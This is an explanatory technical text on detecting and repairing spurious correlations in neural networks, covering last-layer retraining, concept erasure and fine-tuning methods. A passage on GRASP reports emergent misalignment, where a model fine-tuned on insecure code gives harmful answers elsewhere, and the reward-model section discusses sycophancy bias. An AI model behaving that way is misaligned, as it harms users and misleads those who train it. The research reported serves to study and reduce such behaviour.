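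The 30-point rule is also loose. With ten images in each group and a true accuracy of 50% on both, chance alone produces a drop of at least 30 points 13% of the time. With three independent models, about a third of the questions on which the feature had no effect would pass.

Other benchmarks cover spurious features less fully. *MVI-Bench* (2025) pairs normal images with misleading ones, but very few of its cases involve spurious correlations. *TopoPerception* (2025) points out that the wording of a question can give away its answer, so testers should also run the model without the image.

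### What a passed test leaves open

Passing the test shows only that a model can handle the listed features at the tested values, to the precision that the group sizes allow. Even a perfect score on 100 examples is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

A model may also rely on a feature that nobody listed. For example, *UNMASK* recovered six of the eight demographic groups in CivilComments but missed "male" and "female". It also cannot express a shortcut such as writing style as a simple program. Testers who use only such a list would not build the groups that reveal the missing shortcuts.

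Equal accuracy across groups also does not show that the model has learned the intended concept. The earlier digit models labelled every combination correctly while merging most of the digits, and two networks with identical predictions can have different representations. A model may also answer correctly without using the input that was supposed to support the answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from 1,519 biomedical yes/no questions, the models tested kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. The researchers found no sign of memorisation and no giveaway cues in the questions, so the models probably used biology they had already learned.

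## Retraining the last layer

When a test finds low accuracy in some groups, the easiest repair is to keep the representation and fit a new last layer. This works if the network already represents the core feature but gives it too little weight. Training on class labels does not guarantee that the network represents the core feature, since two classes determine only one direction of the representation, so this has to be checked by experiment.

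### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of the repair deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Freeze the representation and discard the last layer.
3. Take held-out data with group labels. Keep every example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression on the representations of these examples, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
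5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random draws and average the weights.

The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so a balanced draw contains 4 × 133 = 532 images. That is far fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, so the fit needs a penalty.

The original results, from 2022, were these:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, before | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
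| Worst group, after | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Average, before | 98.1% | 95.3% | 82.8% | 92.1% |
| Average, after | 94.2% | 91.3% | 82.1% | 87.2% |

On three of the four benchmarks, the new layer came within about 1.5 points of Group DRO or beat it, although Group DRO needs group labels for the entire training set. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works, so they fall when the model stops using the shortcut.

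The earlier test on plain grey backgrounds was the first evidence that the network had learned the core feature. That network's training data included a few birds on the wrong background, so Kirichenko and colleagues trained a second network on data with no such birds. The second network's worst-group accuracy was only 38.4%, but its accuracy on grey backgrounds was 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

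These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so a second test used networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half, as the spurious feature, and an object that was harder to classify in its bottom half. When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new linear layer fitted to balanced data did almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone. When they always agreed, the original networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new layer still corrected this if the bottom half was a digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck.

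Refitting the last layer can also fall well short of retraining the whole network. When an image's shape and texture suggested different classes, an ImageNet network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer to pictures without the original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%.

### Why new weights can be enough

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a Waterbirds network's class scores are roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. A small linear model of such a network shows what retraining changes. Let the representation have two coordinates. The bird score equals the label, −1 or 1, plus normal noise with variance 1. The scenery score equals the background, also −1 or 1, without noise. If the labels are equally common and have correlation $\rho$ with the background, least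 squares gives

$$w_{\text{bird}}=\frac{1-\rho^2}{2-\rho^2},\qquad w_{\text{scenery}}=\frac{\rho}{2-\rho^2}$$

| Birds on matching scenery in the retraining data | Bird weight | Scenery weight | Accuracy on mismatched birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.16 | 0.76 | below 0.1% |
| 75% | 0.43 | 0.29 | 63% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 84% |

The representation is identical in all three rows. If the original training data had 95% matching scenery, retraining on more data of the same kind reproduces the same bad layer. Retraining on balanced data removes the scenery weight. The remaining errors (16%) come from noise in the bird score, which only a better representation could reduce.

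In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) tested whether standard training learns features good enough for new environments. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on several environments, froze it, and fitted a last layer to data that included examples from the test environment. The resulting classifier beat the best existing methods by 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to a network trained end to end with the same extra data, although the gap was about 5 points in a few environments. A last layer fitted the same way to a network with only ImageNet pretraining did not perform well, so the result depended on what the network learned in fine-tuning and not just on having thousands of features to choose from.

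The experiment shows that suitable weights exist, but finding them without data from the test environment is harder. For this, Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that the representation in environment $e$ is a linear function of shared hidden factors, $x=A_e\varepsilon$, and that the label depends on those factors in the same way everywhere. Their method has two parts:

- It whitens the representation separately in each environment, which means rescaling it so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. This undoes $A_e$.
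- It requires the average input of each environment to get equal probability for every class. The last layer then ignores the directions in which the environments' averages differ.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this method gives the smallest possible worst-case error if the test environment adds only limited variation in directions where the training averages agreed. In practice, it scored about 3 points higher than an ordinary linear fit in each of the four environments of one benchmark, but 3.6 points lower in one environment of another. The theorem assumes that standard features are good, so the evidence for their quality comes from the experiment. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that features can be sufficient for prediction without corresponding to meaningful concepts.

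The penalty in the linear fit can itself favour a shortcut. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, write the usual penalty on squared weights as

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the representation in its $k$-th main direction and $v_k$ is the weight on that direction after rescaling to variance 1. If scenery has variance 25 and the bird has variance 1, the same influence on the score costs 25 times as much through the bird. Whitening the representation before the fit removes this difference.

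On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary probe by 13.5 points without group labels, and also improved deep feature reweighting. On CelebA it helped the ordinary probe but made no significant difference to deep feature reweighting, and on MultiNLI it helped neither. Whitening is useful when the spurious feature has high variance, but it does not remove the spurious correlation. In the two-score example, whitening would not change the predictions, because the least-squares weights are fitted without a penalty.

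### Balancing classes instead of groups

Labeling groups requires knowing the spurious feature in advance. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) balanced only the classes in the retraining data. How closely this balances the groups depends on the data set. The shares below are calculated from the validation counts, and the last three columns give worst-group accuracy after retraining.

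| | Smallest group's share, unbalanced → class-balanced | Share if groups were equal | Unbalanced | Class-balanced | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11% → 25% | 25% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CivilComments | 5% → 19% | 25% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | 1% → 3% | 25% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% → 0.7% | 17% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

On Waterbirds, the two kinds of balancing are the same because the validation set has half of each bird type on each background. On MultiNLI, the classes were already equal in size, so balancing them changes nothing. Much of the 32-point gain on CelebA probably comes from class balancing correcting for the rarity of blond hair among both men and women.

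Retraining data with only a few worst-group examples can provide much of the benefit of balanced data. LaBonte and colleagues kept the amount of retraining data fixed, included only a quarter of the worst-group examples needed for balance, and still got 67% of the improvement from balanced data on average. For CelebA, that meant 23 blond men among 368 photographs.

They also tried choosing the retraining examples automatically. The most successful version selected the inputs on which the final network and an early snapshot of it disagreed most, then adjusted the last layer on those inputs. It reached 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI. It needed as few as 20 new class labels, but they still used group labels to tune its settings.

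### Automatic feature reweighting

Another approach uses the original network's mistakes as a stand-in for group labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training data and retrain its last layer on the other 20%. Example $i$ gets the weight

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i)}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_j)}$$

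Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples in class $y$, and $\gamma$ sets how much extra weight mistakes get. A further penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one.

Take two waterbirds and let $\gamma=4$. The network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for the bird on water and 0.2 for the bird in a forest. Both belong to the same class, so $\beta$ and the denominator cancel, and the ratio of the second weight to the first is

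$$\frac{e^{-4\times0.2}}{e^{-4\times0.95}}=e^{4\times0.75}=e^{3}\approx 20$$

If a class has 95 examples like the first and 5 like the second, the five together get slightly more weight than the 95, since 5 × 20.1 is about 100. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives class-balanced retraining.

The network must not have trained on the 20%. A fully trained network gives nearly every training example a high $\hat p_i$, including the ones it memorised, so the weights would hardly differ. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a signal that does work on training examples. The signal is whether a small fixed change to the input flips the prediction, which happens much more often for memorised exceptions than for examples that follow the shortcut. Rebalancing training with this signal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for true group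 labels.

With automatic feature reweighting, worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA. The weights nearly balanced the Waterbirds groups, with shares of 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% at $\gamma=4.4$. No value of $\gamma$ balanced the CelebA groups, because the group with the second-lowest accuracy is 14 times as large as the worst group, blond men, and so receives most of the extra weight. With weights based on true group labels, the same procedure reached 86% on CelebA. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to balance the groups using the original predictions and class labels, but this also failed. The predictions evidently do not contain enough information to isolate blond men.

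The method still needs some group labels to choose $\gamma$ and the penalty, although about five labelled validation images were nearly enough on Waterbirds.

### Why retraining seemed to help on unbalanced data

LaBonte and colleagues reported a result that the two-score example does not predict. They split a data set at random, trained a network on 95% of it and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes in both stages. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than with class-balanced training on all the data. They called the gain a "free lunch" because both parts had the same group imbalance, but they did not explain why it occurred.

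Hill and colleagues initially suspected two effects working together. One was neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class converge to the class average. The majority group would dominate that average, and the last layer would learn to separate averages that reflect the shortcut. Held-out examples do not collapse this way, so retraining on them could find a better boundary. The other was the tendency of gradient descent to approach the maximum-margin classifier, which is robust under some conditions.

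To test for collapse, they measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between class averages:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac1K\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, the two matrices are the within-class and between-class covariances, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. The measure is zero under full collapse. It fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant on all four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

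This test has a weakness. For a ResNet-50, it used 100,352 features (2,048 at each of 49 image positions), but the last layer receives only each feature's average over those positions. These averages could vary less within a class than the full set does.

Two findings count against the maximum margin. The retrained layer had not converged to the maximum-margin direction even after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a group also predicted its test accuracy poorly. Across the groups, the correlations were about 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, −0.14 to 0.06 on CivilComments and 0.21 to 0.50 on MultiNLI. The slow convergence is the stronger evidence because the correlations come from three training runs and ignore misclassified examples.

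Hill and colleagues then set the ratio of minority to majority examples to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for the original training data and the retraining data. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. For comparison, they trained standard networks on both parts together. Retraining gave significant gains only when the retraining data had a higher ratio than the original training data, and it did harm when the ratio was lower.

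For each retraining ratio, they also correlated the worst-group accuracy of retrained and standard networks across the five ratios. The correlations averaged 0.93 for Waterbirds, 0.74 for CelebA, 0.997 for CivilComments and 0.80 for MultiNLI. Each coefficient was computed from only five ratios, and one for CelebA was just 0.35. A high correlation shows only that both kinds of network respond similarly to balance. The direct comparison of gains and losses is better evidence that balance is the cause, and its result also held for a small Swin Transformer on the two image benchmarks.

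Two choices in the earlier experiments account for most of the gain that LaBonte and colleagues found from retraining the last layer. They balanced classes by drawing rare-class examples more often, which damages standard training on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting only the last layer avoided this damage, so they were comparing it with a weak baseline. For Waterbirds, they took retraining data from the validation set, where the groups are more equal in size. Without any balancing, retraining on data with the original proportions gave no clear improvement on any of the four benchmarks. Automatic feature reweighting fits the same explanation because its weights make the groups more equal.

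Group balance alone does not explain the results. On CelebA and CivilComments, a few combinations of balancing methods beat every standard network by at least one standard deviation, perhaps because of the particular examples chosen. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so the best mixture contains more examples from the majority groups.

### How much weight a rare class needs

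Instead of discarding common examples, we can keep them all and give the rare ones more weight. The usual choice is the ratio of the class sizes. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, proved that this is too little when data are scarce. They consider two classes whose representations follow normal distributions with the same spread, and a last layer fitted by weighted least squares. Let $\pi$ be the share of the rare class and $\delta$ the number of dimensions divided by the number of retraining examples. The two classes have equal error when the rare class gets the weight

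$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

If 20% of 500 examples belong to the rare class and there are 100 dimensions, then $\pi=0.2$ and $\delta=0.2$. The usual weight is 4, but the formula gives 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. With 5,000 examples it gives 4.16. No finite weight makes the errors equal once $\delta$ reaches $2\pi$, which happens here at 250 examples. A plausible reason is that a layer with many parameters per example fits the noise in the rare examples, so their extra weight moves the boundary less than it should.

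Increasing the weight on the rare class can bring little benefit. For the setting that Stromberg and colleagues simulate, with class averages 2 units from the centre, their equations give errors of 5.7% on the rare class and 4.1% on the common class at a weight of 4. At a weight of 7, both errors are 5.5%, so the larger weight equalises them mainly by making the common class worse. Discarding common examples until the classes are the same size raises both errors to 9.1%.

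On photographs from CelebA and CIFAR-10, weights larger than the class ratio helped most when there were only 20 retraining examples. To apply the formula, Stromberg and colleagues had to replace the actual number of dimensions with the number that hold 99% of the variance, which was two or three, a choice they call heuristic. The practical advantage of weighting over discarding is also uncertain, since discarding worked better for group-balanced retraining in Hill and colleagues' experiments on CelebA.

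The theorem concerns classes, but groups can also need unequal weights if some are harder to classify than others, even with unlimited data. Suppose two groups have different labels and differ in one score, with averages of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. With equal weights, total error is lowest at a threshold of 0.24, which misclassifies 11% of the first group and 35% of the second. Giving the second group twice the weight moves the threshold to −0.33, and the error is 25% in both groups. Equal weights are a sensible starting point, and one can check on validation data with group labels whether another ratio does better.

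### Conditions for success

| Condition | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| A linear layer can read the core feature from the representation | Worst-group accuracy stays low on balanced data, including the data used for the fit |
| The network has not trained on the retraining examples | The original network already classifies nearly all of them correctly, even in groups where it fails at test time |
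| The groups are more equal than in the original training data | The new layer makes almost the same predictions as the old one |
| There are enough examples of the smallest group | Accuracy is near 100% on the retraining data and much lower on new data, or changes a lot between random draws |
| Any stand-in for group labels finds the right examples | In a small sample with group labels, the worst group still has little total weight |
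| The groups cover the shortcuts that matter | Accuracy is even across the listed groups but drops when another feature changes |

Worst-group accuracy can be low on new data because the representation lacks the core feature or because there are too few rare examples. Adding balanced examples in stages helps distinguish the two causes. If accuracy keeps rising, the last layer needs more training data. If it levels off well below the accuracy the task allows, the final representation has probably lost the core feature or encodes it non-linearly, although an earlier layer may still contain it.

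## Repairing a model when retraining the last layer is not enough

Retraining the last layer can fail because the representation has lost the core feature or mixes it with the spurious one. Suppose the only useful coordinate is the sum of bird type and scenery, each coded as −1 or 1. A waterbird on land and a landbird on water both score 0, so no last layer can tell them apart. If a second coordinate measures the scenery with some noise, the last layer can subtract it and recover the bird type. It classifies 98% of the mismatched birds correctly if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 84% if it is 1. Mixing therefore prevents last-layer retraining from working only when nothing else in the representation measures the spurious feature well enough to subtract it.

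We can locate the problem by fitting the same linear classifier to the same balanced data at several layers. If the classifier does better at an earlier layer than at the last one, the later layers lost or mixed information the network had already computed. If it does badly at every layer, the network probably never learned the core feature in a usable form, and more of the network needs retraining.

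### Mixed features in pretrained networks

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues studied mixing in networks that had never trained on Waterbirds. They fitted linear classifiers to the biased Waterbirds training set, using the frozen features of a ResNet-50. Worst-group accuracy was 60.2% with all 2,048 coordinates and 67.7% with only the 100 that responded most to the bird and least to the background. Selecting coordinates no longer helped if they first rotated the representation randomly. The original coordinates were therefore partly specialised, but not enough for deleting the others to solve the problem. They found no such specialisation in DINOv2, a vision transformer.

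They then trained a linear autoencoder to split the representation into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. This required group labels, and they repeated rare examples until the groups were equal in size. A classifier on the bird part reached 78.7%, or 81.7% when it used only that part's 20 main directions.

For comparison, an ordinary linear classifier reached 82.9% when Darbinyan and colleagues trained it on images with balanced backgrounds, so a linear layer could undo most of the mixing given suitable data. The study shows how mixed features mislead a classifier fitted to biased data, but it does not show last-layer retraining failing.

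### Classifiers on earlier layers

*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) provides stronger evidence against relying on the last representation. Uselis and Oh froze published networks, fitted a linear classifier to each layer, and kept the layer that did best on validation data, which makes the layers after it unnecessary. They tested this under changes in group proportions, colour, image noise and artistic style.

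In one condition, the classifiers trained only on the network's original training data, with no examples from the shifted distribution. Worst-group accuracy for ResNets was as follows (MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with more groups):

| | Classifier on the last representation | Classifier on the best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

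The condition is less strict than it sounds, because Uselis and Oh still used shifted validation data to choose the layer and other settings. The best layer varied between datasets, so someone without such data would not know which one to pick.

When the classifiers could train on the whole shifted validation set, the earlier layer's advantage on Waterbirds vanished, with the last representation reaching 93.9% and the layer before it 94.0%. The last representation therefore still contained the information needed to identify the bird, and the earlier layer had helped mainly because it was less misleading when the training data were biased. But an earlier ResNet layer was still better than the last representation by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST and 6.3 points on MultiCelebA. Non-linear classifiers gave similar results, which suggests that the last representation had lost information and not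 merely encoded it non-linearly. Vision transformers gained much less from using an earlier layer, between −0.2 and 1.3 points on the three datasets tested.

Memorisation may explain the pattern. For each group, Uselis and Oh compared the average squared distance between training and test images, $D_{\text{test}}$, with the average among training images, $D_{\text{train}}$:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\left|\,1-\frac{D_{\text{test}}}{D_{\text{train}}}\right|$$

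On CelebA and MultiCelebA, minority groups had much higher sensitivity in the last representation than in earlier layers. A network that memorises its few training photographs of blond men can move them to the correct side of the boundary, while new photographs of blond men land elsewhere. A classifier fitted to the memorised positions then fails on the new photographs.

### Retraining how the network pools its features

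Many image networks compute each feature at every position of a grid and then average over the grid. Suppose a feature is 4 at a duck's bill, 4 at waves, and 0 elsewhere. If the grid has two positions, one on the bird and one on the background, the average is 2 for both a duck on land and a landbird on water. Before averaging, the two images differ in which position has the 4.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, replace the average with a weighted sum over positions $p$:

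$$h_j(x)=\sum_p a_{j,p}(x)\,A_{j,p}(x)$$

$A_{j,p}$ is the value of feature $j$ at position $p$. Ordinary pooling gives every position the same weight. Here a small attention module computes the weights $a_{j,p}$ from the image, so they can be larger wherever the bird appears. The module and a new last layer are trained on a small balanced dataset, while the earlier layers stay frozen.

Chew and Wang measured a network's reliance on each feature using images that join an object (the core feature) to a handwritten digit (the spurious feature). They replaced either the object or the digit with one from another image and recorded how much the output changed. The object's share of the total change was 69.9% after standard training, 81.6% after retraining the last layer, and 95.2% after retraining the pooling as well. It was 95.6% for a network trained on data where the digit was uninformative.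 Retraining the last convolutional layer instead of the pooling raised the share to only 85.7%, although it adjusts far more parameters.

The gains in accuracy were smaller. On these images, new pooling raised accuracy on minority groups from 75.6% to 79.0%. Across six benchmarks, it improved on last-layer retraining by 1.2 to 4.0 points. On Waterbirds it reached 74.6%, below Group DRO at 76.7%. These networks started from random weights, so weak features probably caused many of the remaining errors. On Colored MNIST, new pooling gave no clear benefit because the colour covers the digit itself, so no position contains one feature without the other.

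### Removing a concept with a linear map

If we know the spurious concept, we can try to delete it from the representation, most simply by finding its direction $v$ and projecting it out. This also damages the core feature if the core feature's direction $u$ is not perpendicular to $v$. For example, if $v=(0,1)$ and $u=(0.6,0.8)$, the cosine between them is 0.8. Projection sets the second coordinate to zero and turns $u$ into $(0.6,0)$, which has $1-0.8^2=0.36$ of the original squared length.

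An oblique projection can delete $v$ and leave $u$ intact, but *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that it must then stretch some other direction by at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$. This minimum is 1.7 here and 7.1 when $\rho = 0.99$, and the stretching amplifies any noise in that direction.

Correlated labels cause a separate problem, even when the directions are perpendicular. The standard method for linear removal is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived in closed form. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the representation $x$, and let $c$ be the vector of covariances between its coordinates and a two-valued concept. Then

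$$r(x)=x-\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}\,c$$

LEACE gives every coordinate of the representation zero covariance with the concept, so no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. Among all affine maps that do this, LEACE changes the representation least.

Now apply it to the earlier two-score model of a Waterbirds network, with its noisy bird score and exact scenery score. If 95% of birds are on matching scenery, label and background have a correlation of 0.9, so $c=(0.9,1)$. The formula gives

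$$r(\text{bird},\ \text{scenery})=(\text{bird}-0.9\times\text{scenery},\ 0)$$

The scenery coordinate is gone, but the formula has also subtracted 90% of it from the bird score. An average waterbird on water now scores 0.1 and one on land scores 1.9:

| Accuracy of the first coordinate | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 84% | 84% |
| After LEACE fitted to the biased data | 54% | 97% |

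Landbirds have the mirror-image problem. The repair has helped the rare birds and left the common ones close to guessing.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose SPLICE, a version of linear concept removal that also preserves the covariance between the representation and the label. They prove that projections that delete the same directions give the same predictions after the last layer is refit without a penalty, so SPLICE would not help here in that case. It can make a difference when the refit includes a penalty or when the last layer stays fixed, as it usually does in a language model.

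In this example, it is better to estimate $c$ on balanced data or within one class at a time. Either way, $c$ points along the scenery axis (its length cancels out of the formula), so LEACE removes the scenery without changing the bird score. An observer could still guess the scenery from the bird, since waterbirds are usually on water, but the classifier no longer uses the scenery.

### What a non-linear classifier can still recover

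A representation can still reveal a concept when the covariance between them is zero. Suppose one coordinate is −3 or 3 for images with water and −1 or 1 for images without it. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, yet the rule "further than 2 from zero" identifies the water every time. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example in two dimensions. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), even a linear score can still rank examples better than chance, because the guarantee covers the expected loss and not the ranking.

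If a concept is removed just before a linear last layer, the classifier cannot use any non-linear trace of it that remains. After removal in the middle of a network, however, the later layers are non-linear and may rebuild the concept from that trace.

A variant called Oracle LEACE uses each example's true concept label to change the representation even less. EleutherAI's *oracle leace* warns that the method can increase the information about the concept available to non-linear classifiers. For instance, if a coordinate contains whole numbers and the eraser subtracts 0.3 from one group's values and adds 0.3 to the other's, the decimals reveal the group.

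Non-linear traces of a concept are harder to remove. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that earlier methods, which train a non-linear adversary to find the concept, often erase it incompletely and can be unstable. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the concept gradually and track how much useful information disappears with it. More capable models, whose representations separated the concepts better, lost less useful information.

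### Blocking a spurious pattern during fine-tuning

Deleting a concept from a language model can also remove legitimate uses of it. An alternative is to keep fine-tuning from making the model rely on the concept more. This matters in practice because a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One explanation is that every training example combines the coding task with the persona of a malicious programmer, and the model learns both.

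In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) developed GRASP, which needs no labels for the persona. GRASP uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable change $\Delta W$ to each of many frozen weight matrices.

1. Fine-tune in the usual way and save each $\Delta W$.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in each $\Delta W$, given by its leading singular vectors $u$ and $v$.
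3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At every step, remove that pattern from the gradient $g$:

$$g\ \leftarrow\ g-(u^{\top}g\,v)\,uv^{\top}$$

The original model keeps whatever it already stored along this pattern.

The strongest pattern is the spurious one only under certain assumptions. The persona must push the weights in the same direction in every example. The task must be varied enough to spread its effect over many directions, say $r$ of them, with roughly equal strength. The persona's average push, of size $\alpha$, must also be much larger than the task's, of size $m$. With many examples, the product of the two cosines between the estimated and true directions is then at least about

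$$1-\frac{2m}{\alpha\sqrt r}$$

When the persona is five times as strong as the task and $r=16$, this is 0.9. If the task is stronger, the theorem guarantees nothing, but the procedure still returns a pattern and removes it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the pattern before deciding whether to remove it.

They tested three cases:

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect: usual → GRASP | Task measure: usual → GRASP |
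|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32-billion-parameter model | Misaligned answers: 4.0% → 0.0% | Insecure code written: 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Misaligned answers: 2.7% → 0.5% | Adherence to the training style: 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Rise in right-leaning answers: 13.7 → 6.1 points | Financial content: 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

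The insecure-code result is the strongest. With a version that used labelled examples to find the direction, misalignment returned to 3.3% after a second pass through the data, while with GRASP it stayed at zero after three. However, the 800 test answers came from only eight questions, so they are weak evidence about other topics. In the financial case, the original model scored 1.69 for content before fine-tuning, so GRASP reduced the damage that fine-tuning did to the advice but did not improve on the original model.

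### Separating spurious factors in reward models

Reward models often favour long answers or answers that agree with the user. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to separate factors like length and agreement from the rest before training the reward model. They assume that an invertible function turns hidden factors into the text. An observed variable $S$, such as answer length, represents the bias. Factors that depend on $S$ count as spurious, and the rest count as core.

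They prove that the data identify the core factors as a block, up to any invertible transformation within the block. This is enough for a reward model, where it doesn't matter which coordinate represents accuracy and which politeness. The main assumption is that the probability of any event involving the spurious factors differs between at least two values of $S$.

This assumption is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose a spurious factor follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for short answers and 1 for long ones. The probability that it lies between 0 and 1 is 34% in both cases, so the assumption fails. It also fails for every other continuous factor when $S$ has finitely many values. In the simulation by Ng and colleagues, $S$ had two values, so the theorem does not apply, but the method still recovered the core factors fairly well, with an average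 $R^2$ of 0.83.

The definition of "core" also causes a problem when better answers tend to be longer because they explain more. The quality of the explanation then depends on length, so the method treats that quality as spurious. LEACE damaged the bird score for the same reason.

A second theorem covers biases that nobody has measured. It assumes several human raters, each with a reward that is a linear function of some of the factors, and shows that the factors they all use can be identified. These are the core factors if every rater uses all the core factors and no spurious factor influences every rater. For example, if all raters prefer longer answers, length will be counted as a core factor.

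Ng and colleagues mention length as an example, but their main experiments test other biases. For sycophancy, they inserted "Yes, you are right." so that it usually accompanied correct answers in training, then weakened this link at test. For concept bias, they used shoe reviews in which positive ones mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table shows the lowest accuracy over the test mixtures:

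| | Sycophancy | Concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 47% | 31% |
| Earlier method with an invariance penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Reward model on the core factors | 63% | 60% |

Guessing gives about 50%, so the repaired models avoid the worst errors but are still inaccurate. On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on all the learned factors, both core and spurious, reached 55%, so most of the gain over 31% came from the new encoding rather than from separating the factors.

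### Comparing repairs with eight minority images

Repairs are hardest to compare when minority examples are scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April 2026 by Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, tested five methods with few minority examples. It used five image collections, including faces, tissue slides and ovarian follicles. For four of them, Delzer and Bender made two versions with different group proportions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. Each minority group had 8 training and 2 validation images. All methods started from the same biased ResNet-18.

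Three of the methods build on tools for explaining a model's decisions:

- P-ClArC estimates the direction of the spurious concept and projects it out.
- RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty if movement along that direction changes the scores.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation edits each image until the model changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

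The averages below, calculated from the nine reported results, are for runs in which the methods that need group labels had the true ones.

| Method | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

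Counterfactual distillation had the highest mean accuracy across groups in six of the nine cases. But its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, a source of information the other methods lacked. Bender also helped develop the method. On one version of the tissue slides, the method left the mean unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Deep feature reweighting was also at a disadvantage because, to give every method the same data, the researchers refitted the last layer on 32 images from the original training set, most of which the network had already memorised. On the follicle data, where it had 93 images per group, it came second with 82.7%, just behind counterfactual distillation at 83.9%.

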